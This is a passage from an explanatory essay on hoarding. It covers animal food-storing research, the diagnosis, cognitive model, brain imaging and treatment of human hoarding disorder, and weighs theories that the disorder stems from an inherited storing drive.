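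"Wanting" food and "liking" it can occur separately. Rats that have lost nearly all their dopamine will not seek food and may starve beside it, but they still lick their lips normally when researchers put sugar on their tongues. Dopamine therefore seems to matter much more for "wanting" than for "liking". An animal with too much "wanting" could work hard for things that bring it little pleasure.

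This division does not match Craig's exactly. His phases are kinds of behaviour, while "wanting" and "liking" are processes behind behaviour, and an animal can "want" its next mouthful in the middle of a meal. The distinction still helps in interpreting the stimulation experiments. Roman-Ortiz and colleagues found that mice spent more time in a chamber where the light came on, but this result alone does not show whether the mice found the stimulation pleasant or were only drawn to it.

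### Does uncertainty strengthen the drive?

*How foraging works* (Anselme and Güntürkün, 2019) proposes that an unreliable food supply increases food-seeking beyond ordinary "wanting". The paper starts from two findings that researchers had mostly studied separately. Small birds, both wild and captive, often put on fat or store more food when the supply becomes unpredictable. In the laboratory, many animals respond more strongly to an unreliable signal for food than to a reliable one.

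In a typical laboratory test, a lever appears in a rat's cage for a few seconds and food follows, whatever the rat does. Many rats learn to press and nibble the lever anyway. If food follows only half the time, at random, they often press it more. Anselme and Güntürkün say this effect is easy to reproduce, but some studies did not find it.

In a proposed mechanism called "incentive hope", unpredictable food raises an animal's stress hormones, these increase the release of dopamine, and the animal then searches harder or for longer. The animal need not feel hope. The mechanism would be useful when food is scarce, because an animal that gave up after a few failures might starve.

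The proposal does not imply that animals like uncertainty. When they can choose, they generally prefer a reliable signal. They do often prefer food after a variable delay to food after a fixed one, but a standard equation for how delay reduces the value of a reward can explain this:

v = a / (1 + k × d)

Here v is the reward's value to the animal, a is its amount, d is the delay, and k is how steeply value falls with delay. Suppose a is 12, k is 1 and the delay is fixed at 5 seconds. The reward is then worth 12/(1 + 5), or 2. If the delay is instead either 1 second or 9 seconds, with equal chances, the average delay is the same, but the reward is worth 6 half the time and 1.2 the other half, so it averages 3.6. The animal may prefer the variable option because it sometimes gets food quickly, not because it enjoys the uncertainty.

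Anselme and Güntürkün tested their idea in a computer model of a small bird searching for insects. A safe world contained 800 food items, each with a reliable cue. Two riskier worlds contained less food and an equal number of misleading cues. The programmers gave the birds in these riskier worlds extra motivation to search.

| Simulated world | Food items | Misleading cues | Share of the area explored | Fat reserves |
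|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 800 | 0 | 19% | Roughly stable |
| Moderately unpredictable | 200 | 200 | 68% | Rose |
| Highly unpredictable | 60 | 60 | 56% | Fell |

The simulated birds ended up fatter in the moderately unpredictable world than in the safe one, although the unpredictable world held only a quarter as much food. But the extra motivation was built into the program. The model shows that such a mechanism could help a bird survive, unless food becomes too scarce, but not whether real birds have it.

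In one of more than twenty commentaries on the proposal, Smulders, Boswell and Henderson (2019) object that the body already adjusts foraging to its energy balance, the difference between the energy it takes in and the energy it uses. Unpredictability may be one of many factors that act on the same dopamine system, which would make a special mechanism unnecessary. This is a serious objection because animals with an unpredictable supply often go short of food as well. To separate the effects of unpredictability and shortage, researchers could give two groups of animals the same total ration and keep them at the same weight and fatness, but feed only one group at irregular times. Anselme and Güntürkün predict that animals with irregular meals will work longer for food than animals with regular ones. If that happened in this experiment, energy balance alone could not be the reason.

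In another commentary, Wang and Hayden argued that a search for information might produce the same behaviour. An animal that keeps checking a poor food source may be finding out whether the source has improved. *Freely foraging macaques value information in ambiguous terrains* supports this to some extent. Many species visit a slowly refilling source more often than its yield seems to justify if they cannot predict when it will refill, and a model of information gathering explained this behaviour in macaques. Anselme and Güntürkün accept a need for information in some cases, such as when gerbils spent more time at a bowl with 200 seeds hidden in sand than at one with 1,000 seeds in plain view. The disagreement is partly about whether this need is an alternative to "incentive hope" or a form of it.

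Anselme and Güntürkün also use their mechanism to explain gambling and obesity, which would make both cases of evolutionary mismatch. A slot machine resembles the rat's lever because the outcome is uncertain and trying harder doesn't improve the odds. Searching harder could have helped an ancestor find food, but it only keeps a gambler playing. For obesity, they point out that poorer women in rich countries are more likely to be overweight if they cannot count on having enough food. Almiron-Roig and colleagues reply in a commentary that obesity is also common among people without such worries, for whom cheap, energy-rich food is a likelier cause. Uncertainty may therefore contribute to some human overconsumption but not explain it in general.

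### How one step can run without the others

If each step has its own readiness and its own cues, Tinbergen's sum applies to each step separately. Suppose, with invented figures, that a fox takes a step whenever its readiness and the outside cue add up to at least 10. The fox has just eaten, so its readiness to search and to eat is low, but its readiness to kill has fallen less:

| Step | Readiness after a meal | Cue in an empty field | Total | Cue in a henhouse | Total |
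|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 2 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Kill | 5 | 0 | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| Carry away | 4 | 0 | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Eat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 6 |

In the empty field the fox does nothing, and an observer would conclude that a meal had ended its hunting. In the henhouse it kills a hen but does not carry it away or eat it. The next hen is still within reach, so the cue for killing stays at 8 and the fox kills again. In the wild the other birds would have fled and the cue would have dropped to zero, which is what usually stops the killing in Kruuk's explanation. If the fox's readiness to carry were one point higher, it would start removing the hens, and the same killing would look like food storage.

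Hormone experiments suggest that when a hamster or rat has a full food bin but an emptied store, its readiness to carry food can stay high while its readiness to eat hardly changes.

Nobody has measured these quantities in a fox, and the steps are not fully independent in any of the animals above. Hunger can increase several of them at once, and the cells Tan and colleagues studied affected chasing, biting and eating together. But because the steps are partly independent, a new environment can set off one without the rest if it provides a strong cue for that step and removes whatever normally ends it, such as the prey escaping or the store filling up.

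## What goes wrong in hoarding disorder?

In Miller and Postman's experiment, rats did not resist when their neighbours took their pellets. People with hoarding disorder often find it very painful to lose their things, even things other people consider rubbish. Many also acquire too much, but their central problem is that they can't part with what they have.

Psychiatrists used to regard hoarding mainly as a symptom of obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), in which people have intrusive thoughts and feel driven to repeat certain acts. Hoarding became a separate diagnosis in 2013, in the fifth edition of the American diagnostic manual (DSM-5). Most people who hoard do not have OCD.

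### The diagnosis

The American Psychiatric Association, which publishes the manual, lists four main criteria:

- The person has persistent difficulty parting with possessions, whatever they are actually worth.
- The difficulty comes from a perceived need to save the things and from distress at discarding them.
- Possessions clutter the rooms the person lives in until the rooms are hardly usable, or would do so if relatives, cleaners or the authorities did not intervene.
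- The hoarding causes serious distress, or harms the person's social life, work or safety.

Clinicians must also rule out other causes, such as a brain injury or a depression that leaves someone without the energy to clear up. They add a descriptive label, or specifier, "with excessive acquisition", to the diagnosis if the person also collects, buys or steals things they don't need or have no room for. A person can have the disorder without acquiring things excessively. Clinicians use a second specifier to record whether the person recognises that the hoarding is a problem.

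The main diagnostic criteria refer to the need a person feels, and only the specifier for acquisition refers to actual need. A man who has kept every newspaper for thirty years meets the third criterion if he can't reach his stove. If he kept the same useless newspapers in a large barn, he might not qualify for the diagnosis.

Excessive acquisition is very common among people with hoarding disorder. The medical news site MDedge reports figures from the psychologist Randy Frost, a leading researcher on hoarding. More than 70% of the patients in one sample said they acquired things compulsively. About 60% bought compulsively and 51% compulsively took free items. On a questionnaire, 92% scored at least one standard deviation above the average for a normal sample. That threshold is quite low, since about one person in six would reach it if scores in the general population followed a bell curve.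 The 70% figure is probably a better guide to how many patients have a serious problem with acquiring.

A home can fill up even if its owner acquires no more than other people do, because discarding slightly too little for many years is enough. In an invented example, ten things a week enter a house as post, shopping and gifts, and only seven leave. The house gains 156 things a year, or 4,680 in thirty years. Excessive acquisition makes this happen faster.

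This may partly explain the usual course of the disorder. Zaboski, Merritt and colleagues (2019) combined 25 studies and found that symptoms began at an average age of 16.7, with signs of two peaks. Severity then tends to increase with each decade. Andrews-McClymont and colleagues report that clutter and difficulty discarding begin at similar ages, while problems with acquiring generally start later, so in many patients the difficulty discarding probably comes first.

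*Prevalence of Hoarding Disorder*, a 2019 analysis by Postlethwaite, Kellett and Mataix-Cols, pooled 11 studies with 53,378 participants and estimated that 2.5% of adults have the disorder, with a confidence interval from 1.7% to 3.6%. Rates were similar in men and women. All the studies came from developed countries.

Hoarding also differs from collecting. A collector usually plans what to acquire, keeps to a theme, and organises and displays the items. According to the American Psychiatric Association, people who hoard mostly acquire on impulse, when they see something they could own. In Tinbergen's terms, an outside cue seems to cause much of this acquiring.

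### How a newspaper stays in the house

Frost and Tamara Hartl proposed the most widely used explanation of hoarding in 1996. Their cognitive-behavioural model explains the disorder by thoughts, feelings and habits that keep one another going. *Hoarding Disorder and Diogenes Syndrome* (Certo, Nombora and colleagues, 2025) lists its four parts as problems with processing information, problems with emotional attachment, avoidance, and mistaken beliefs about possessions. Each part gives the man with the newspapers a different reason to keep them.

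Someone who has kept thirty years of daily newspapers may have trouble sorting them. Most people treat old newspapers as a single category and decide once to throw them all out. People who hoard tend to treat each object as unique, which psychologists call underinclusive categorisation. One paper has an article about a bridge and another has a recipe, so each needs its own decision. There are about 11,000 papers, and at a minute each they would take more than 180 hours to go through. Andrews-McClymont and colleagues cite controlled studies that found both this kind of categorisation and slower information processing in people who hoard.

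He may also be attached to the newspaper, perhaps because it came out in the week his wife died. Clinicians distinguish this sentimental saving from instrumental saving, in which a person keeps something for its use. He may keep the same newspaper for both reasons, as a memento of his wife and for its recipes.

His beliefs about possessions make discarding something feel even more serious. Smith, Nathwani and colleagues, in *Beliefs about possessions associated with Hoarding Disorder*, describe four kinds of belief that researchers commonly measure, about emotional attachment, responsibility, memory and control. He may think it is wrong to waste a paper someone could still read, that he will forget the article if the paper goes, or that nobody else should touch the pile. Dolan (2024), in *Neuroscience research finds brain changes linked to improvements during hoarding disorder treatment*,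 quotes a typical belief of patients: "I am responsible for the well-being of my possessions".

Finally, he avoids the decision. He becomes anxious when he picks up the paper and thinks of throwing it away. The anxiety stops once he puts it back, and this relief makes him more likely to put the next paper back too. Psychologists call this negative reinforcement. Because he keeps the paper, he never finds out whether he would have missed it.

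The evidence supports the model's claims about beliefs, but not strongly. Smith and colleagues reviewed 30 studies and pooled 24 of them. People with stronger beliefs of these kinds tended to have more severe symptoms, but the association was small to medium. All the studies measured beliefs and symptoms at the same time, so they can't show which came first.

Treatment studies offer somewhat better evidence. Smith and colleagues cite two in which patients' beliefs weakened during therapy, and this change statistically accounted for part of the improvement in their symptoms. But therapy also gives patients practice in discarding. A man who has thrown away fifty newspapers without regret may stop believing he needs to keep newspapers, so the change in behaviour would have come before the change in belief.

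### Fifty papers and a shredder

In 2012, the psychologist David Tolin and colleagues published the best-known experiment on discarding. They scanned the brains of 43 adults with hoarding disorder, 31 with OCD and 33 healthy adults while they decided what to do with real possessions. Scientific American's *Brain Scans of Hoarders Reveal Why They Never De-Clutter* describes the method. Participants brought a stack of unsorted papers from home, such as junk mail and newspapers. In the scanner, each participant saw images of 50 of these papers and 50 that belonged to the researchers, and pressed a button to keep or discard each one. Afterwards the researchers shredded every discarded paper in front of the participant, who knew from a practice session that this would happen.

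The groups made quite different decisions about their own papers:

| Group | Own papers discarded (average, out of 50) | Own papers kept |
|---|---|---|
| Hoarding disorder | about 29 | about 21 |
| OCD | about 37 | about 13 |
| Healthy | about 40 | about 10 |

People with hoarding disorder kept about twice as many papers as healthy people but still discarded more than half. They took an average of 2.8 seconds to decide, compared with 2.3 for healthy people, and reported more anxiety, indecisiveness and sadness than either comparison group.

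They may have discarded so many papers because the task made it hard to put off a decision. *Distinct Brain Activity in Hoarders* (2012), a summary by the US National Institutes of Health, reports that participants had only six seconds for each paper. At home, a person can put a newspaper back on the pile and decide some other day. Tolin's team thought that avoiding decisions about possessions described the disorder better than wanting to keep everything.

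The scans differed mainly in two regions. The anterior cingulate cortex, near the middle of the brain, helps detect possible errors when the right answer is uncertain. The insula, a fold on each side of the brain, is involved in unpleasant feelings and in judging risk and importance. Both regions were more active than in the other groups when people with hoarding disorder decided about their own papers, and less active when they decided about the researchers' papers. Ownership apparently made no difference to brain activity in the OCD group, according to the National Institute of Mental Health's *Brain Hubs Boil When Hoarders Face Pitching Their Own Stuff*.

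The abnormality was larger in patients with more severe hoarding, greater indecisiveness or a stronger sense that things were "not just right". Tolin's team suggested that the extra activity may make patients feel less certain about the outcome, so that discarding junk mail seems riskier than it is.

This explanation is plausible, but the difficulty of deciding could also cause the activity. Anyone who found a choice painful might show more activity in regions that respond to risk and unpleasant feelings. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to ‘neural mechanisms of decision making in hoarding disorder’*, David Mataix-Cols, a professor at King's College London, points out that the results show which regions are involved in these decisions, but not what causes the difficulty.

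### Conflicting scans

Earlier studies had different results. *Biomarkers of Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Subtypes*, a 2025 review, describes one that found less activity than usual in the anterior cingulate of people with both OCD and hoarding. In other studies, researchers provoked hoarding symptoms during a scan and found extra activity in several other regions towards the front of the brain.

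Differences in method may explain some of the conflict. The study that found low activity scanned people at rest, while Tolin's team scanned them as they made decisions. Tolin's patients also had low activity when the papers belonged to someone else, so the anterior cingulate may be underactive in general and overactive only when patients are deciding about their own possessions. The earlier studies also examined people who had OCD as well as hoarding, which may have affected the results.

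*Functional Neuroimaging Test of an Emerging Neurobiological Model of Hoarding Disorder* (2020) supports the main finding from 2012 with a larger sample of 79 people with hoarding disorder and 44 without it. The patients again had unusually high activity in the insula and anterior cingulate when they made choices about possessions, and this activity correlated with their clutter and difficulty discarding. The researchers did not find the abnormalities that studies before 2012 had reported in other regions.

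If overactivity in the anterior cingulate caused the hoarding, successful treatment should work by reducing that overactivity. Tolin, Levy and colleagues tested this in *Changes in neural activity following a randomized trial of cognitive behavioral therapy* (2023), with 64 patients who either had 16 weekly sessions of group therapy or were put on a waiting list. Activity fell in several regions, but changes in the regions the researchers had chosen in advance did not account for the improvement in symptoms. They concluded that the emerging model of the disorder in the brain needed re-examining. Activity in the anterior cingulate before treatment helped predict how well a patient would do, so the region may still matter in some other way.

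Dolan reports that Kelly Knowles and colleagues scanned 58 patients before and after therapy. As patients' beliefs about possessions weakened, activity in part of the right insula increased during decisions to discard, whereas Tolin and colleagues had found decreased activity in part of the left insula in their trial. Knowles warns that such changes may not last and may not be why patients improve.

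### What treatment achieves

The usual treatment is a form of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) based on Frost and Hartl's model. Patients practise sorting and discarding their possessions so that discarding becomes less distressing. They also question their beliefs about their possessions, and learn to make decisions and organise their homes.

*Decluttering Minds*, by O'Brien and Laws, combined 41 studies of psychological treatments, with 1,343 participants. Symptoms fell by an average of 1.09 standard deviations during treatment, a large change, and follow-ups in 18 of the samples found that the improvement lasted. But some patients might have improved without treatment. The difference between treated patients and control groups in the eight randomised trials was 0.75 standard deviations, which is a better estimate of the treatments' effect.

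Even after such an improvement, many patients still have symptoms severe enough for a diagnosis. One analysis found that only 24% were "very much improved" after an average of 26 sessions over about a year. Cornelissen, Gumancik and colleagues (2026) note in *The relationships between hoarding-related behaviours and disordered eating* that many people drop out of treatment and fewer than a third of those who finish report clinically significant improvement. Participants in O'Brien and Laws's studies were about 55 on average and about three-quarters were women, so it is less certain how well the treatments work for men and younger people.

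O'Brien and Laws did not find that CBT worked better than other psychological treatments. This could mean that changing the beliefs in Frost and Hartl's model is not essential. But there were few studies of each alternative, and some alternatives, like CBT, had patients practise sorting and discarding, which may be what helps.

There is less evidence that drugs help. According to the American Psychiatric Association, several antidepressants and stimulants have shown some benefit in small studies, but no controlled trials support their use.

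### Clearing a home by force

Relatives, landlords and councils sometimes remove a person's possessions without real consent. *Exploring experiences of forced clearances in people with hoarding difficulties* (Parker, Waddington and Gregory, 2026) reports interviews with nine people in the United Kingdom who had been through this between about seven weeks and 37 years earlier. Seven scored above the questionnaire threshold for probable post-traumatic stress disorder. One scored zero, and recognised that the family member who cleared the home had meant well.

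Several participants described an urge to replace what they had lost in a clearance. One "started hoarding even more" and felt a need to collect twice as much, so that another clearance could not take everything. Another drove around looking in bins for the missing things, while thinking it was ridiculous. A third acquired more to recover a sense of identity.

Clearance did change the behaviour of one participant, who had been told to clear a flat or lose it and afterwards took the clearance as a reminder to keep it clear. But the participant still scored 52 on a hoarding questionnaire on which 40 indicates a clinical problem. A threat of eviction may keep rooms usable even if the person still finds it hard to let things go.

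The interviews show how a clearance can make hoarding worse, but not how often it does. Parker and colleagues accepted only people who still had hoarding disorder, which excluded anyone whose hoarding had ended after a clearance. They recruited mainly through support groups and had no comparison group of people who kept their possessions. They also cite an earlier report that clearances do not bring lasting improvement, which makes it less likely that these nine people were unusual.

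In a case that Certo and colleagues describe, the urge to hoard also persisted after the hoard was gone. A 35-year-old woman with hoarding disorder and severe OCD kept litter, food and other things at home, all neatly labelled. Doctors admitted her to hospital several times so that others could clean the house, but on the ward she gathered rubbish in her handbag and bedroom closet. Her condition stabilised on a higher dose of an antidepressant. About ten years later she moved in with her mother, where she did not hoard again but still wanted to.

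### Reasons that fit every object

The same woman recognised that her behaviour was a problem, but said that everything she kept could be useful someday, including the trash. Patients with hoarding disorder often defend a possession by its future use. This is the reason a squirrel's acorns are not excessive in October, so it deserves a fair test. A newspaper is worth keeping for its use if

p × f × b > s

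Here p is the chance that the man will want the paper, f is the chance that he can find it when he does, b is its value to him if he finds it, and s is what he loses by keeping it, including space. Suppose that p is 1 in 100 and b is 20 dollars. With 50 papers on a shelf, f might be 90%, so keeping the paper is worth 18 cents, and s is almost nothing. With 11,000 papers in unsorted piles, f might be 5%, so keeping it is worth one cent, and s has grown to include the loss of a usable stove.

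Saying that the paper might be useful someday means only that p, the probability that it will be useful, is greater than zero, which is true of nearly any object. The argument is as convincing for the last paper as for the first, even though there is far less reason to keep the last. Someone who relies on it can consider every object and never find one to discard.

People who have been poor or homeless may have more reason to expect to need things. In *Understanding hoarding behaviours in the context of homelessness*, Zortea, Symington and colleagues (2026) compared 47 people with hoarding difficulties who had been homeless in the past ten years, 43 with hoarding difficulties who had not, and 39 who had been homeless but did not hoard. Both hoarding groups feared future shortage more than the group that did not hoard. The researchers had expected the first group to fear it most, but recent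 homelessness did not clearly add to the fear. They also cite a similar finding that people who hoarded feared shortage about as much whether or not they had grown up in need.

The fear of going without therefore seems more closely linked to hoarding than to actual experience of shortage. The participants reported their own symptoms, and Zortea and colleagues caution that keeping things can be a practical response when a person has very little. Even so, these results are hard to explain if patients simply learned from past shortages how much to save.

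The urge to keep a thing may often come before the reason for keeping it. The woman in the case report said she stopped taking her medication because it would leave her unable to hoard and organise. If she had kept the trash only for its future use, she would have had no reason to avoid a drug that reduced the urge. She used her reasoning to defend the urge when she might have used it to correct it. But other patients may keep things because of what they believe, and the evidence that these beliefs weaken as patients improve fits either order.

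A therapist could learn more by leaving the object in place and meeting the need the person gives as the reason for keeping it. For example, the therapist could give the man with the newspapers a searchable digital copy of every issue, where he could find articles far more reliably than in the piles. If he then let the papers go, his concern for future use was probably sincere and an important reason he kept them. If he kept them and gave another reason, such as the feel of the paper or the duty not to waste it, arguing about each reason would probably not get his kitchen cleared.

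## Does human hoarding come from an inherited storing drive?

Several writers have suggested that hoarding disorder is a distorted form of the inherited drive that makes squirrels bury acorns. The idea has at least three versions, which lead to different predictions.

### Three versions of the idea

The most familiar version of this idea is that hoarding is an evolutionary mismatch. People inherited a drive to gather and keep useful things, which did little damage when there were few things to keep, but now that goods are cheap, it can lead them to fill a house. Tufts Now's *The Hoarding Gene* (2013) describes hoarding as "gathering gone awry" in a species of hunter-gatherers. In Scientific American's *Hoarding Can Be a Deadly Business*, the psychologists Scott Lilienfeld and Hal Arkowitz raise the possibility that the disorder reflects an evolved urge to stockpile for times of scarcity.

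A bolder version from 2019 treats hoarding disorder as a possible atavism, an ancestral trait that reappears long after a species has lost it, such as the small hind legs occasionally found on whales. On this view, early mammals stored food, and people still carry the behaviour in a dormant form that trauma can reactivate. Its proponents suggest using shrews to study it.

Ma, Wang and Hu (2025), in *Impact of Childhood Environmental Unpredictability on Hoarding Behavior*, propose a third version, which is mainly about ordinary people rather than those with hoarding disorder. They regard hoarding as a normal strategy for uncertain times and expect people who had an unpredictable childhood to adopt it more readily.

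| Version | Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A storing drive meets cheap goods | Hoarding is more common where goods and storage are cheap | Similar rates whether goods are cheap or expensive |
| Trauma reawakens a dormant behaviour | Trauma comes before the hoarding | Many people who hoard without any earlier trauma |
| A normal strategy for uncertain times | People hoard more when the future is uncertain and less when it is secure | Hoarding that does not follow uncertainty |

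### Shortage and trauma

Underfed rats store more food, so if people have a similar drive, we might expect those who have lacked necessities to hoard more. In *The hoarding of possessions* (1993), Randy Frost and Rachel Gross found no evidence of this. The people who hoarded bought extra things to avoid running out and carried more "just-in-case" items in their pockets, bags and cars. But they had not lacked money, food, clothing or adequate housing significantly more often than other people, according to Zortea and colleagues.

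Landau and colleagues reported a similar result in *Stressful life events and material deprivation in hoarding disorder* (2011). They interviewed 24 people with hoarding disorder, 20 with both hoarding disorder and OCD, 17 with OCD alone and 20 with neither, and found no link between hoarding and material deprivation. But with 44 people who hoarded and 37 who did not, the study was likely to detect a difference only if it was fairly large, roughly 0.6 standard deviations or more.

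The groups did seem to differ in housing. Zortea and colleagues report that about 20% of those who hoarded had lived in inadequate housing at some point, compared with 5% of the healthy group and none of those with OCD alone. But some of those who hoarded had been evicted, and hoarding can lead to eviction, so the hoarding may have come before the housing problems.

Rates of hoarding among homeless people are hard to interpret for the same reason. In an American survey that Zortea and colleagues cite, 18.5% of residents in supported housing for homeless people had seriously cluttered rooms, far above the estimated rate of hoarding disorder among all adults. But staff rated the clutter in a single room, which fills up much faster than a house.

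There is more evidence for a link with trauma. In Landau and colleagues' study, people who hoarded reported more traumatic and stressful events than people in the other two groups, and those who reported more events had more severe symptoms. Of the people who hoarded, 52% linked the start of their hoarding to stressful circumstances.

This only partly fits the idea of a dormant behaviour. Nearly half of those who hoarded made no such connection, and people whose hoarding began in early childhood made it significantly less often. Those who did make it were looking back over many years and may have searched their memories for an explanation. Even if trauma does cause hoarding, it may do so by making people more anxious, more attached to their possessions or less willing to make decisions, rather than by triggering an ancient behaviour.

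### Unpredictable childhoods

Ma and colleagues tested their version in several ways, with very different results. They first looked at 44,844 users of Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer website, and treated the number of items a user had bookmarked as a sign of hoarding. Users who had answered questions about unstable childhoods had bookmarked an average of 117 items, compared with 104 for users who had answered questions about stable childhoods. The numbers varied so much from user to user that this difference was only 0.02 standard deviations, which they call negligible. Answering a question about moving house as a child is also poor evidence that the user moved often.

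They then gave 137 students one of two invented news articles, about either a severe national employment crisis or a stable and prosperous country. Students who read about the crisis agreed more strongly with beliefs typical of hoarding, averaging 5.31 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.85 for the others. The effect was moderate, and the article probably caused it, because the students were assigned to the articles at random. But the experiment changed only the students' view of the present, not their childhoods, and it didn't measure what they kept.

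The strongest association came from a survey of 1,411 people, in which the correlation between an unpredictable childhood and hoarding was 0.47, so one measure statistically accounts for about 22% of the variation in the other. Six of the nine questions about childhood were about parents' unpredictable emotions, and three were about moving house. None was about running short of food or other necessities. Anxiety about close relationships also statistically accounted for much of the association. These results are at least as consistent with people turning to possessions for comfort as with a drive that protects them from shortage.

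Ma and colleagues surveyed 662 of these people during the COVID-19 pandemic and the other 749 after China had relaxed its restrictions. As they expected, the link with childhood was weaker in the second group. But hoarding scores were higher in that group, when they should have been lower if hoarding is a strategy for uncertain times. Perhaps people still had things they had bought during the pandemic. Finding out would require following the same people over time.

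Ordinary foresight can explain some panic buying without an inherited response to uncertainty. Someone who expects the shops to be empty next week has a good reason to buy more today, and if they eat the extra rice and then go back to their usual shopping, they have provided for a future need. *A Biopsychosocial Approach to Understanding Panic Buying* connects panic buying with distress and insecure relationships and considers a remote evolutionary origin, but this example doesn't require one.

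### Storage that costs almost nothing

Computer files are a useful test of the cheap-goods version because people can keep thousands of them for almost nothing. Researchers call it "digital hoarding" when people constantly acquire digital content without managing or deleting it. *From the Cluttered Room to the Full Hard Drive* (Bravo-Adasme, Cataldo and colleagues, 2026) cites reports that people have about 1,000 unread emails on average.

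Researchers gave questionnaires to 344 students at a Chilean university. Students with more symptoms of physical hoarding also reported more digital hoarding, and these symptoms predicted digital hoarding better than anything else the researchers measured. Stress, enjoyment and memory problems were weaker predictors of both kinds of hoarding, while anxiety, attention and difficulty making decisions did not predict either. Together, the factors explained 37.6% of the variation in digital hoarding.

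Some people may therefore have a general tendency to keep things, whether or not the things take up space. But the researchers adapted their digital questionnaire from a standard one about physical hoarding, so similar questions may account for some of the overlap. They also surveyed students only once, on one campus, so they can't tell whether physical hoarding leads to digital hoarding.

The average person's full inbox is weak evidence of a storing drive. Sorting 1,000 emails at five seconds each would take more than 80 minutes, while keeping them has almost no downside and a search can find any of them later. Keeping the emails is therefore sensible, by the same reasoning that makes keeping the 11,000 newspapers a bad choice. A better test would be to offer people free, automatic deletion of files that they agree are useless. If some people refused or found it distressing, a reluctance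 to tidy up would not fully explain their reaction.

### What heritability can show

Hoarding runs in families, but relatives share homes and habits as well as genes. Researchers can separate these influences by comparing identical twins, who share essentially all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half of the genes that vary between people. If both kinds of twins have equally similar surroundings, a simple estimate of heritability is

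h² = 2 × (r₁ − r₂)

Here r₁ is the correlation in hoarding between identical twins, r₂ is the correlation between fraternal twins, and h² is the share of the variation between people that comes from genetic differences. If the correlations were 0.50 and 0.25, for example, h² would be 0.50.

In *Prevalence and heritability of compulsive hoarding* (2009), Alessandra Iervolino and colleagues collected questionnaires from 5,022 British twins and estimated heritability at about 50%, using data from women whose average age was 55. But in *Prevalence, Comorbidity and Heritability of Hoarding Symptoms in Adolescence* (2013), Ivanov, Mataix-Cols and colleagues found that surroundings explained most of the variation among 15-year-old girls and genes played a negligible role, although genes did matter for boys. Perhaps genetic differences among women have more effect once they run their own homes and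 nobody else clears up.

As with the inherited differences between rat strains, neither result shows that hoarding was ever useful. Strong natural selection tends to reduce heritability by removing the less successful variants. For example, nearly everyone is born with two legs because of their genes, yet the heritability of leg number is close to zero because most people with fewer legs lost a leg to accident or disease.

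Genes could also affect hoarding without affecting any drive to store. Frost and Gross found that people who hoard tend to be indecisive and perfectionist. If indecisiveness is partly inherited and leads people to put off discarding things, hoarding will be partly inherited too. Animal breeders may also have accidentally produced collecting habits that don't come from a drive to store. According to Tufts Now, Munchkin cats, a short-legged breed, collect jewellery and other small shiny things, and some Doberman dogs carry shoes, toys and other household items to a particular spot. These habits may well be inherited, but it is hard to see how they would have helped a wild cat or wolf.

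### A brake in the cortex

The most direct evidence for a hidden drive comes from people who began to collect after a brain injury. *A neural basis for collecting behaviour in humans* (Anderson, Damasio and Damasio, 2005) studied 86 people with damage confined to particular parts of the brain. None had a history of psychiatric illness or abnormal collecting before the damage. A close relative of each person completed a questionnaire about the person's collecting, and the researchers mapped the damage with detailed brain scans.

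Thirteen of the 86 had become abnormal collectors. They accumulated huge amounts of useless things and carried on despite the obvious harm and other people's attempts to stop them. They did no worse than the others on tests of memory, planning and similar abilities, so general confusion does not explain the collecting. All 13 had damage to the mesial frontal region, the inner surface of the frontal lobes where the two halves of the brain face each other. This region includes part of the anterior cingulate cortex.

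Most of the deeper structures that drive rodents to acquire and keep objects were intact in these patients. Anderson and colleagues therefore proposed that these structures also give people a tendency to collect, and that the mesial frontal cortex normally restrains it and adjusts it to the circumstances. In terms of Tinbergen's sum, this adds a brake:

i + e − b ≥ th

Here b is the strength of the brake, and i, e and th are still the urge, the pull of the object and the threshold. Suppose, with invented figures, that i is 4, e is 3 and th is 5. With a brake of 3, the total is 4, which is below the threshold, and a person walks past a broken umbrella in the street. If an injury reduces the brake to zero, the total rises to 7, which is above the threshold, and the same person takes the umbrella home, even though the urge is no stronger.

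The collecting was new and the damaged area was the same in every case, so it is reasonable to conclude that the damage caused the collecting. The existence of an old drive underlying the collecting is an inference. The same region might help people judge what an object is worth or notice that the house is already full, and people who lost these abilities could accumulate a lot without any special urge to store.

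These patients also did not have hoarding disorder in the strict sense, since the diagnosis excludes hoarding caused by a brain injury. When Tolin and colleagues' patients made decisions about their own papers, their anterior cingulate was more active than usual. A weak brake would more naturally go with low activity, unless the region works harder when the brake isn't effective.

### Rats with the opposite result

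In Stamm's study, researchers at Caltech removed small pieces of cortex along the midline of the brain in 15 rats, about 13% of the cortical surface on average. The number of pellets the rats stored fell by an average of 73%. If this area restrains storing in rats too, the damage should have made them store more. In eight other rats, the researchers removed the same amount of cortex from the sides of the brain, and storing hardly changed.

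Rats with midline damage carried home only a few pellets and ate them, while the other rats built up a large pile and ate little of it. Slowness or weakness does not explain the difference, because both groups took about seven seconds to fetch a pellet, weighed the same as before and began to store after the same number of days. The damage seems to have stopped the rats from storing extra food while leaving fetching and eating intact, which is further evidence that these steps have partly separate controls.

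Later experiments mostly agree with Stamm. Andrews-McClymont and colleagues list several in which damage to the medial prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain's midline, reduced storing. In one, rats injured soon after birth stored normally once they grew up, but rats injured as adults never recovered.

The same review contradicts itself on how this compares with people. In one passage it reports that Anderson and colleagues found increased activity in the mesial frontal cortex of abnormal collectors, and concludes that in both rats and people damage reduces hoarding and activity increases it. But Anderson and colleagues found damage in this region, and it was associated with more collecting, the opposite of the rat result. Elsewhere the review correctly describes their theory that damage to the cortex releases the behaviour.

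The rat and human findings may be compatible if the midline cortex of a rat does a different job from the mesial frontal cortex of a person. The rat region may help to organise storing, which is a normal and useful activity for rats, while the human region may help people decide when to stop. Another part of the rat brain may also restrain storing. Andrews-McClymont and colleagues cite an experiment in which damage to the hippocampus, a structure important for memory, greatly increased storing in underfed rats, and another from 1951 that suggested the cortex restrains storing. Both explanations are possible, but either would remove the simplest reason for comparing the species, which is that the same region does the same thing in both.

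### Analogy and shared ancestry

Two species can have similar traits because they inherited them from a common ancestor (homology) or because the traits evolved separately (analogy). A bat's wing and a human arm have matching bones because both come from the forelimb of an early ancestor. A bat's wing and a butterfly's wing are analogous because both produce flight, but their common ancestor had no wings.

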